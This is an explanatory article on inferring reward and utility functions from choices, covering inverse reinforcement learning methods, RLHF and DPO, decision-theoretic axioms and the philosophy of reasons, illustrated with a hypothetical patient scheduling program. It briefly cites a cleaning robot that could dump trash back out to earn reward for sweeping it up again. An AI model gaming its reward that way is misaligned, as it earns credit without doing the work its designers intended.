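# Inferring reward functions from observed choices, and when inferred preferences should be rejected as unreasonable

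## What is inferred from choices, and what could make it unreasonable?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from a record of what someone did. A reward function gives each state or action a number, and the methods treat the person as trying to accumulate those numbers. Preference learning, a related approach, starts from comparisons, such as which of two options a person picked, and usually produces a utility function, which scores the options. Economists were inferring preferences from purchases decades before either method existed. An inferred preference is a claim about what someone wants that an observer makes because a fitted reward or utility function implies it.

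Suppose a hospital gives its patients a scheduling program that learns from the bookings they accept. One patient needs a painful treatment every week. She repeatedly books an hour-long session on a Tuesday when she could have had a ten-minute session on another day, even though each minute hurts equally in either session. The program fits a reward function to her bookings, and the best fit gives pain on Tuesdays zero weight and pain on any other day full weight. The program therefore starts to fill her Tuesdays with the hospital's longest sessions whenever this spares her a few minutes of pain on a Thursday.

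Most people would think that something has gone wrong here, but it is less clear what. Perhaps she has no such preference, and her sister can only drive her on Tuesdays. Or perhaps she does have it, in something like the form philosophers call future-Tuesday indifference. In that case the inferred reward function is exactly right, and the problem, if there is any, is with the preference itself.

### States, actions and rewards

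The standard setting for inverse reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions. It consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

The patient's choice can be modeled with three states. In the state "untreated on Monday", she has two actions: booking Tuesday's hour or booking Wednesday's ten minutes. Booking Tuesday's hour takes her straight to "treated", where nothing further happens. Booking Wednesday's ten minutes takes her to "untreated on Wednesday" with no pain on the way, and the ten minutes then take her to "treated". Every move has a probability of 1.

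The return is the sum of the rewards that a policy brings, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward one step away is worth nine tenths of the same reward now. Suppose that each minute of pain carries a reward of −1. Booking Tuesday then has a return of −60, and booking Wednesday has a return of 0 + 0.9 × (−10), which is −9. An agent who maximises the return books Wednesday. Now set the reward for Tuesday's minutes to zero and leave everything else alone:

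| Policy | Return if every minute of pain costs 1 | Return if Tuesday's minutes cost 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Book Tuesday's hour | −60 | 0 |
| Book Wednesday's ten minutes | −9 | −9 |

The same booking is a bad mistake under one reward function and the best choice under the other. Impatience cannot explain the booking, because Wednesday's return is between −10 and 0 for any γ, far above −60, and a patient who discounts the future heavily has even more reason to postpone the pain.

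The assumption that people act, more or less, to maximise a sum of rewards is a strong one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find it both in inverse reinforcement learning and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains systems on people's judgements of their outputs. They also point out that a reward depends only on the current state and action. If the state doesn't record a promise made last week, no reward function can express a preference for keeping it. Similarly, the patient's function can single out Tuesdays only because the designers included the day of the week in the state.

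### What a utility function represents

An older way of assigning numbers to preferences starts from a ranking. Suppose a person can compare any two of a finite set of outcomes, and either prefers one or is indifferent (completeness). Suppose also that whenever she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity). Then there is a function u such that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B. The numbers represent only this order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains, any other function that preserves it works equally well, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 900, 2 and 1.

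To capture how much she prefers one thing to another, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered rankings of lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. They applied completeness and transitivity to these rankings and added two more axioms. Continuity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as getting B for certain. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she still does when both options carry the same chance of giving her some third outcome C instead.

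They proved that a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if some function u on outcomes represents it by expected utility, meaning that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its average utility, weighted by the probabilities, is at least as great. The ranking determines u except for its zero point and unit, which can be changed by adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number.

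For an ordinary patient, we might measure utility by assigning 1 to no pain and 0 to Tuesday's hour, then finding the gamble between those two that she considers exactly as good as Wednesday's ten minutes. If that gamble has a one-in-six chance of the hour, Wednesday's session has a utility of 5/6.

Wednesday's session has a utility of 5/6 because of the gambles she would accept, so the number does not explain why she accepts them. It also does not measure pleasure or how well her life goes. She does not need to calculate anything, because on the standard account, in the words of the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility.

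The axioms also put no limit on what she prefers, which is their most important feature for the Tuesday problem. Because the theorem is an "if and only if", ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms whatever utilities the outcomes are given. Suppose no pain has a utility of 1, an hour of pain on Tuesday also has a utility of 1, and ten minutes of pain on Wednesday has a utility of 0. A patient with these utilities would accept a certain hour of pain on Tuesday to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of ten minutes on Wednesday. Her preferences are coherent, which means that they satisfy the axioms. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, accordingly describe normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

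Incoherent preferences can lose a person money, according to the money pump, the best-known argument for transitivity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, and a dealer trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She ends up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she keeps paying however much she has already paid, which not everyone accepts. In any case, the patient's ranking contains no cycle, so she can't be exploited this way.

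Philosophers dispute the axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that being unable to rank some outcomes, such as the destruction of the pyramids and the extinction of the giant panda, is not a failure of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods like these as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite value, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. These are mostly objections that the theory forbids too much, whereas the patient's case raises the concern that it allows too much.

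### From a choice to a preference

So far we have taken the ranking as given. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and keeping mental states out of economics. In the simplest version of revealed preference, a person reveals X to be at least as good as Y when she picks X from a set of options that also contains Y. Her choices can then be tested for consistency. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if she ever picks X when Y is available, she never picks Y and rejects X from a set that contains both.

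Sensible people can break the axiom, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A visitor stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. He has now chosen tea over home and home over tea, but reasonably, because he learned something about his friend from the new option. The patient could likewise take a ten-minute session as a sign that the ward is overworked.

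Most economists have not fully accepted Samuelson's view, but the debate about what a preference is continues. Some economists treat preferences only as summaries of what people choose. Mentalists, including the philosopher Daniel Hausman, hold that a preference is a state of mind, and that the actions people choose depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences. The mentalist view seems right for the patient, at least. Her bookings are evidence of what she prefers only when combined with a guess about what she believed, and perhaps nobody told her that Wednesday's session lasts ten minutes.

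Choice, preference, desire and value judgement are therefore distinct, though easy to confuse. Her choice is an event that happened on Monday, when she clicked on the Tuesday slot. Her preference is a comparison that she makes, or is disposed to make, between two options. A desire has a single object, so she can prefer one appointment without desiring either. A judgement that an option is good, or better than another, is a claim about its value. She can make that claim against her own inclinations, as people do when they judge it better not to eat a third biscuit but take it anyway.

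The word "preference" is ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three meanings: being disposed to choose one thing over another, liking it more, and judging it better all things considered. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that welfare economics is stuck because it misses a distinction between two senses of the word, one closely connected to choice and the other to welfare. A single sense can't easily cover both, because people choose partly for the sake of others, a tradition, or justice, and such choices can leave them worse off.

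A function fitted to behaviour mixes all of this together. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads among the things that shape revealed preferences alongside people's values, with nothing in the resulting ranking to tell them apart. The zero beside the patient's Tuesdays would look the same whether it came from indifference to pain, the sister's car or a booking page that offers Tuesday by default.

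### Reasons, and two kinds of rationality

Asking whether a person should have the preferences she does makes sense only given some idea of a normative reason, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defines as "a consideration that counts in favour of" doing something. There can also be normative reasons for wanting or feeling something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) contrasts normative reasons with motivating reasons, the ones a person acts on. For example, a finance minister may have a good normative reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax will reduce obesity in children, but her motivating reason may be that her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

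For the patient, fifty extra minutes of pain are a normative reason against choosing Tuesday. The lift from her sister is a normative reason for it, and may well outweigh the pain. A default setting on the booking page may explain her choice without counting in favour of it. A preference is unreasonable when normative reasons do not support it. In her case, that would be indifference to pain merely because it falls on a Tuesday, without a reason such as the lift or a better nurse.

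The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together, from substantive rationality, which is responding to normative reasons. Someone who intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to take it is structurally irrational. An observer can see this without knowing her grades or whether she would enjoy being a doctor. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse may have attitudes that fit together, in which case criticising him requires knowing something about the odds of the bet and the importance of savings.

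The patient's ranking is coherent, so any argument that it is unreasonable has to object to what the patient prefers.

Preferring something does not always seem to give a person a reason to pursue it, so the patient's preference for Tuesdays may not give her a reason to book them. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives an example in which Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. If she does not intend to use the cleaver, her attitudes are inconsistent, but it hardly follows that she has a reason to use it, because she could equally resolve the inconsistency by giving up the murder. Similarly, showing that hour-long Tuesday appointments are the best means to what the patient prefers does not yet establish a reason for more of them.

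Not everyone accepts this division of rationality into two kinds. Some philosophers use "rationality" only for coherence, but they agree that reasons settle what people ought to do, so the disagreement makes little difference in the patient's case. Others try to reduce one kind to the other. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend a deep distinction between the two and also call the substantive kind "reasonableness".

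The more important disagreement is about where reasons come from. On a simple desire-based account, a fact gives someone a reason to act when it helps to explain how the act would get her something she desires. If the patient does not care about pain on Tuesdays, its badness gives her no reason to avoid it, unless the pain frustrates some other desire. On a value-based account, reasons come from what is good or bad, so pain can be a reason against choosing Tuesday whether or not she cares about it. Others treat the idea of a reason as basic and do not explain it in other terms. So anyone who calls her preference unreasonable must either take a side in this disagreement or base the objection on her own desires.

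Whether a choice is unreasonable also depends on what the person knew. A woman who eats fish without knowing it contains salmonella has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational. If the hospital never told the patient how short the other sessions were, her bookings may be reasonable given what she knew, even though a better-informed adviser would have told her to book Wednesday.

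### Whether she has it, and whether to act on it

Whether the patient has the preference that the fitted function implies is a separate question from whether the program should act on that preference if she does.

More bookings, a conversation with her or the discovery of the sister's car would all be evidence about whether she has the preference. None of them would show that the hospital should act on it by giving her an extra fifty minutes of pain every week. The answers to these two questions can differ in either direction. If the sister's car explains everything, the inferred indifference to pain is false, but it is still a good idea to offer her Tuesdays, though not the longest Tuesday sessions. If she truly does not mind the pain, the inference is correct, but a decent nurse might still hesitate to book the hour.

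Some positions nearly eliminate one of the questions. If preferences are only patterns of choice, as some economists hold, then a function that fits all of a person's actual and potential choices fully captures her preferences. If a good assistant simply satisfies preferences, then establishing what a person prefers settles what the assistant should do. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) rejects this second view, finding no clear ground for giving revealed preferences authority over what artificial agents ought to do. It treats satisfying them as at best a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy. Philosophers of welfare who share this worry usually propose filtering a person's preferences before counting them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that paternalism will be difficult to avoid if anyone other than that person does the filtering.

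## How is a reward function fitted to choices?

Suppose the hospital's scheduling program has eighty of the patient's bookings to learn from. For forty of them, the hospital offered her thirty minutes of treatment on Tuesday or ten on Wednesday, and she chose Tuesday 36 times. For the other forty, it offered ten minutes on Thursday or twenty on Wednesday, and she chose Thursday 36 times. So she usually avoids ten extra minutes of pain when neither session is on a Tuesday, but usually accepts twenty extra minutes when the longer session is on a Tuesday.

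The program's designers first decide what a reward can depend on. They pick two features, which are measured properties of an outcome: minutes of pain on a Tuesday and minutes of pain on any other day. Each minute carries a penalty of t on a Tuesday and d on any other day, so a session's reward is −t times its length in minutes if it falls on a Tuesday and −d times its length otherwise. Fitting a reward function to her bookings then means finding values for t and d.

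### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with a policy that they took to be optimal, and worked out which reward functions would make it so. The derivation, as Oh sets it out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is short. Relabel the actions so that the policy takes action a₁ in every state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and P₁ the table of probabilities of each next state when the agent takes a₁. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. Listed state by state, the values satisfy

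V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. Since rewards here depend only on the state, the agent collects the current one whatever it does, and actions differ only in where they lead. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average. If Pₐ is the table for another action a, this means that P₁V is at least as large as PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

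(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy, because the agent can't do better by acting differently. Any constant reward satisfies the condition for the same reason.

The patient's pain depends on bookings rather than states, but the same reasoning applies. She chose an hour of pain on Tuesday over ten minutes on Wednesday. With γ at 0.9, that choice was optimal if 60t is no more than 9d. This holds when t is 0 and d is 1, when t is 0.1 and d is 1, and when both are 0.

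To choose among the reward functions that pass, Ng and Russell take the gap in each state between the value of the policy's action and the value of the next-best action. They then maximise the sum of these gaps, with a limit on how large rewards can be and a penalty on their size. The problem is linear, so ordinary linear programming software can solve it.

This tie-breaking rule excludes the zero reward, but it can also select extreme rewards. Ignoring the penalty, the patient's gap is 9d − 60t. If both costs must lie between 0 and 1, the gap is largest when t is 0 and d is 1, which means she is completely indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, although a t of 0.1 would also explain her booking. If the designers allow costs as low as −1, the gap is even larger when t is −1, and the program infers that she enjoys pain on Tuesdays.

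The eighty bookings raise a different problem, because someone who always takes the best option will take each of two options some of the time only if they are equally good. Ignoring discounting, the patient's mixed record on Wednesdays and Thursdays would require 10d to equal 20d, so d would have to be zero. Her mixed record on Tuesdays and Wednesdays would then require t to be zero too. The only reward function of this form that makes all eighty bookings optimal is therefore the one with d and t both zero, which Ng and Russell wanted to exclude. A usable method has to allow for some choices that are not optimal.

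### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to learn from someone's behaviour without determining which reward function is correct. Their main example was driving. A driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng said they could drive but could not confidently specify how much weight each factor should get.

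They assumed that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of its features, w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w the unknown weights. For any policy π they defined the feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π are the average discounted amounts of each feature that the policy brings. Because the reward is a sum of the features weighted by w, the expected return of the policy is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same return, whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε, provided that the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1.

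The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert a margin above ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Some mixture of the collected policies then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

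The patient's eighty bookings contain 1,080 minutes of pain on Tuesdays and 480 on other days. If a program booked sessions with the same totals, her reward would be exactly the same, whatever t and d are. If her reward also depended on something that the two features miss, the program's bookings might give her less reward than her own, but Abbeel and Ng's result shows that the loss would be at most proportional to the size of the missing part.

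That is a good guarantee for a program that only has to imitate her, but we can infer little from it about what she wants. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward function. The hospital's program goes beyond imitation when it books hour-long sessions, which none of the eighty weeks included, and it needs values for t and d to do that.

### Maximum-entropy fitting

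Matching features also leaves open which mixture of behaviours to use. For example, many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average interstate mileage and average number of left turns in a thousand taxi trips. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed using the distribution with the greatest entropy. Entropy is −Σ P log P, summed over the possible paths, and it is greatest when every path is equally likely. Maximising it while matching the averages adds no preference for one path over another beyond what the averages require.

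The form of the answer follows from calculus. To maximise entropy while holding the average of each feature fixed, one introduces a multiplier for each feature and sets the derivative to zero. The logarithm of a path's probability then equals a constant plus the multipliers times the path's feature totals. The multipliers are the reward weights, which Ziebart and colleagues call θ:

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

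Here f(path) lists the feature totals along the path, so θ · f(path) is the path's reward. Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials for all paths, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and an extra unit of reward multiplies a path's odds against any other path by e, or about 2.72. This is the logit choice model, which assumes that a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Many machine-learning researchers call it Boltzmann rationality.

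To fit the weights, the method maximises the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the paths people actually took. For m observed paths the logarithm of the likelihood is

L(θ) = Σ θ · f(observed path) − m log Z(θ)

and its gradient, divided by m, is

average features observed − average features expected under θ

If drivers drove more interstate miles than the current weights predict, a gradient step raises the weight on those miles. The fitting stops when the observed and predicted averages agree, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition. When each action has only one possible outcome, the likelihood has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

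The number of paths grows exponentially with length, so listing them all is infeasible. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, adding up at each junction the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue. An action's probability is its share of that sum. A forward pass from the starting point then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each road segment, and from those the expected features.

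They tested the method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, with more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described a route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. After fitting the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of the other 7,403:

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of distance correct |
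|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Logit over single actions, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

On the stricter measure, the model does almost ten percentage points better than assuming that drivers take the fastest route, and about two points better than the next-best method. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say the model predicted nearly 80% of paths correctly, but that figure is the average share of a route's distance that the model got right. It matched at least nine tenths of the route in only about half of the trips.

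The 2008 method needs an approximation when actions have random outcomes. Rawat and Rust explain that the entropy of whole paths then includes randomness in the world as well as in the choices, which biases the fitted agent towards taking risks. A 2010 version by Ziebart and colleagues counts only the randomness in the choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

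### The patient's weights

Each of the patient's weeks has only two paths, so the fit needs no software. In the logit choice model, the difference in reward between two options equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. She chose Tuesday over Wednesday 36 times to 4, which is odds of 9 to 1, and chose Thursday over Wednesday at the same odds. The fitted rewards for Tuesday and Thursday are therefore each higher than Wednesday's by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.197.

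Start with the weeks that have no Tuesday session. Thursday's ten minutes have a reward of −10d and Wednesday's twenty have a reward of −20d:

−10d − (−20d) = 10d = 2.197, so d = 0.2197

In the other weeks, Tuesday's thirty minutes have a reward of −30t and Wednesday's ten have a reward of −10d:

−30t − (−10d) = 10d − 30t = 2.197

Since 10d is already 2.197, 30t must be zero. The fitted penalty is about 0.22 for each minute of pain on other days and exactly 0 for each minute on a Tuesday. Avoiding ten minutes on Wednesday is enough to explain why she books Tuesday nine times out of ten, and any penalty for Tuesday's minutes would make the predicted share of Tuesday bookings too low.

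The gradient reaches the same place by comparing minutes. With both costs at zero, the model predicts that she splits every pair of options evenly:

| | Tuesday minutes | Minutes on other days |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in eighty bookings | 1,080 | 480 |
| Expected when t = 0 and d = 0 | 600 | 800 |
| Expected when t = 0 and d = 0.2197 | 1,080 | 480 |

The first step of the search raises d. It also lowers t below zero, because she accumulated more Tuesday pain than an even split would produce. As d grows, her aversion to Wednesdays accounts for the extra Tuesday pain, and t returns to zero.

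The fitted d of 0.22 is relative to the randomness of her choices, so it does not measure how much a minute hurts. A patient who felt the same pain but chose more erratically would have a smaller d. The fit does give usable ratios and odds, and some of the odds are alarming. Because t is zero, the length of a Tuesday session has no effect on the calculation. The model therefore predicts, at the same 9 to 1 odds, that she would choose an hour or even six hours on Tuesday over ten minutes on Wednesday.

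### Adding a prior

A single best pair of numbers doesn't show how well the data support it. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a prior, the probability of each possible reward function before any choices are observed. It multiplies each function's prior probability by the likelihood of the observed choices under that function, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each reward function given the choices. With many features, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so the method draws samples from it.

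If the prior on t and d is flat, the posterior is roughly a bell curve around the fitted values, with a standard deviation of about 0.025 for t and 0.053 for d. A t of 0.04, nearly a fifth of the fitted value for other minutes, is quite compatible with the patient's bookings. So we can't tell from the eighty bookings whether she is completely indifferent to Tuesday pain or just minds it much less than other pain.

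Her bookings do give strong evidence against the hypothesis that she minds every minute equally. Among reward functions that weight all minutes equally and never make pain attractive, the best fit has a weight of zero, which means she chooses by coin toss every week. The fitted pair makes her bookings about six trillion times more likely than that. With the same features and choice model, hardly any reasonable prior could outweigh this difference.

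A prior can also distort the fitted reward function without anyone noticing. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's margin method gives the same answer as finding the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and so favours functions with many zero weights. This assumption suits a robot's maze, where most squares probably have no reward. For a patient, it biases the program towards treating her as indifferent to things before she has booked anything.

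The Bayesian method also applies the logit formula to individual actions, giving each a probability based on the return of the best plan after it, whereas Ziebart and colleagues apply it to whole paths. They illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Their maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model gives each road at the first junction a probability of one half, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The two models agree when each decision has only one step, as in the patient's bookings.

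### Learning from comparisons

Writing a reward function by hand often goes wrong. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes a cleaning robot that earns a reward each time it sweeps up trash, so it could dump the trash back out to sweep it up again. A person can more easily watch two short video clips of a robot and pick the better one. AIhub cites the method *Deep RL from Human Preferences*, which learns a reward function from these comparisons.

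The usual model for pairs is the Bradley-Terry formula. If option A has a score of u(A) and option B a score of u(B), the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

This is the logit choice model with two options. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(u(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A))), so the probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the scores. If u is a session's reward, this is the formula that gave the patient's costs of 0.22 and 0.

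Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses it on the outputs of language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a neural network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. The training minimises

−log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

averaged over all the comparisons. This is maximum likelihood, as with the taxis, but a network that reads the whole answer replaces the 22 features. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, and subtract a penalty when its probabilities move too far from those of the original model.

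Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model. It relies on the fact that the second stage of training has a known solution. Let π₀ be the original model, π the trained one, and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives an answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. This leaves

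P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − β log(π(A)/π₀(A))))

The only unknown is now the policy itself, so the developers can fit it to the comparisons directly, in one stage.

Suppose the hospital did this with a program that starts out booking Tuesday and Wednesday equally often, with β at 1. After training on the forty weeks that offered a Tuesday, it would book Tuesday nine times in ten. The program would contain no number for how bad Tuesday pain is. The formula still implies a reward for each booking, which a doctor could calculate from the probabilities, but only if she thought to do so. With a separate reward model, she could at least inspect the rewards before anyone acted on them.

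### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists have been fitting reward functions to sequences of decisions since the 1980s, using a method they call dynamic discrete choice. Daniel McFadden applied the logit formula to single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to people who consider the future consequences of their choices. In an August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust compare this tradition with inverse reinforcement learning and find that researchers in the two fields separately developed nearly the same mathematics.

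The economists' starting point is that an observer never sees everything the person sees. When the person takes action a in state s, she gets r(s,a) plus an extra amount ε(a), which she knows and the observer does not. She always takes the best option given both. If the extra amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve whose spread depends on a scale τ, then her choices look to the observer like logit choices:

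P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ), summed over the available actions b

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking a and choosing well afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × the average of V over the next states

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The last two equations are the "soft" Bellman equations, which replace the highest value in the standard equations with a logarithm of summed exponentials. For example, suppose the patient can choose between Thursday's ten minutes, worth −2.197, and Wednesday's twenty, worth −4.394. With τ at 1, the value V of having this choice is −2.092, slightly more than the value of the better session, because in some weeks an unrecorded circumstance will make the other session preferable.

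Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning reaches the same equations by adding an entropy bonus to the agent's reward. Rawat and Rust find this interpretation odd and see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. They describe Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as treating the same randomness as error in optimising.

The formula can't show which of these readings is correct, though the hospital would want to know. On four occasions the patient took ten minutes on Wednesday instead of thirty on Tuesday. An economist would suppose that she had some unrecorded reason to prefer Wednesday in those weeks. A helpful program might correct the four bookings if they were slips, but should leave them alone if she had her reasons.

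Machine-learning researchers mostly use the reward function to train an agent, while economists use it to predict what people will do after a change in policy. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past data contain little evidence of how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whom Rawat and Rust cite, fitted consumers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They found that combining a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

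Rawat and Rust cite studies in which a model fitted only to an experiment's control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. But they stress that such predictions depend on hard-to-verify assumptions about rewards and beliefs, and that researchers have done relatively little to adapt either tradition to people who optimise imperfectly.

Rust's original algorithm has two loops. The outer loop tries out reward weights, and for each trial the inner loop solves the whole decision problem to find the choices those weights imply. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid solving the problem again for every trial. Under the soft equations, the log odds between two actions equal the difference in their Q values, divided by τ. Researchers can therefore estimate the odds from the data first and work back from them to the rewards.

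### Classification and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this shortcut by showing that the maximum-entropy problem can be split into two tasks that standard software can solve.

First, a classifier uses a record of states and actions to estimate π(a|s), the probability of each action in each state. The logarithm of this probability is already a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. For the patient, this gives Tuesday's session a reward of log 0.9, or −0.105, and Wednesday's a reward of log 0.1, or −2.303. This reward function is useless as an account of what she wants because it only rewards her for doing whatever she tends to do.

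To choose among the many rewards that fit equally well, the method adds a normalisation. In each state s, the average reward under some reference rule for choosing actions must equal a known number g(s). The reference rule might always pick "do nothing", for instance, with a reward of zero. The method then solves

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ × the average of Q at the next step under the reference rule

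This is the second task, and regression can handle it. Start with a guess for Q, compute the right side for every recorded step, fit a regression that predicts the result from the state and action, and use its predictions as the next guess. When Q settles, the reward is

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − the average of Q(s,·) under the reference rule + g(s)

The method does not use trial weights or repeated planning. In the paper's experiments, it recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier procedure that requires a fixed reference action, and it remained accurate as the number of actions grew.

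The patient's case has no next step to consider. Suppose the reference rule always picks Wednesday's ten minutes. If the designers set the reward for that option at 0, Tuesday's thirty minutes get +2.197, as if she enjoyed them. If they set it at −2.197, Tuesday's thirty minutes get exactly 0. Her bookings determine the difference of 2.197 between the two rewards, but the designers have to choose the level.

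The same paper points out that a maximum-entropy reward function can explain any behaviour that gives every action a nonzero probability. If a person does not choose in the way the model assumes, the procedure still returns a reward, but it may not be hers. With any method in this family, a perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the choice model is true.

### What the fit has assumed

The patient's zero depends on her bookings and on three things that the designers supplied: the features, the choice model and her beliefs.

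The features include an assumption about arithmetic. Two features measured in minutes imply that the twentieth minute of a session costs as much as the first. The designers could as easily have let the cost grow with the square root of a session's length, as it might if patients get used to the pain, or with the square, as it might if pain wears them down. Each version reproduces the eighty bookings perfectly:

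| How a session's cost grows | Weight on other days | Weight on Tuesdays |
|---|---|---|
| With its length | 0.220 | 0 |
| With the square root of its length | 1.677 | 0.567 |
| With the square of its length | 0.0073 | −0.0016 |

She minds Tuesday pain about a third as much as other pain under the square-root version, and likes it under the squared version. The features also cover only the pain on Tuesdays and leave out everything else, such as her sister's car, so the weight on Tuesday minutes also reflects whatever else is good or bad about the day.

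The logit choice model assumes that equal differences in reward produce equal odds in every kind of week. If ten minutes fewer on an ordinary day give odds of 9 to 1, twenty minutes fewer must give 81 to 1, but the eighty bookings don't test that. The model also assumes that her choices are equally noisy in both kinds of week. If she chose twice as carefully when a Tuesday was on offer, the same 9 to 1 would reflect half the difference in reward, and t would be 0.037 instead of 0. Biases that consistently push her choices in one direction would also distort the fit, and a single noise level can't capture them.

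Her beliefs matter because she chooses between sessions based on how long she expects them to be, but the fit used their actual lengths. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions implicitly assume that people's expectations match the real probabilities. Economists call this assumption "rational expectations". If researchers already know the reward, they can sometimes infer beliefs instead. In a study that Rawat and Rust cite, Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and inferred from the direction of serves what the servers believed about their chances. They attributed suboptimal play to distorted beliefs.

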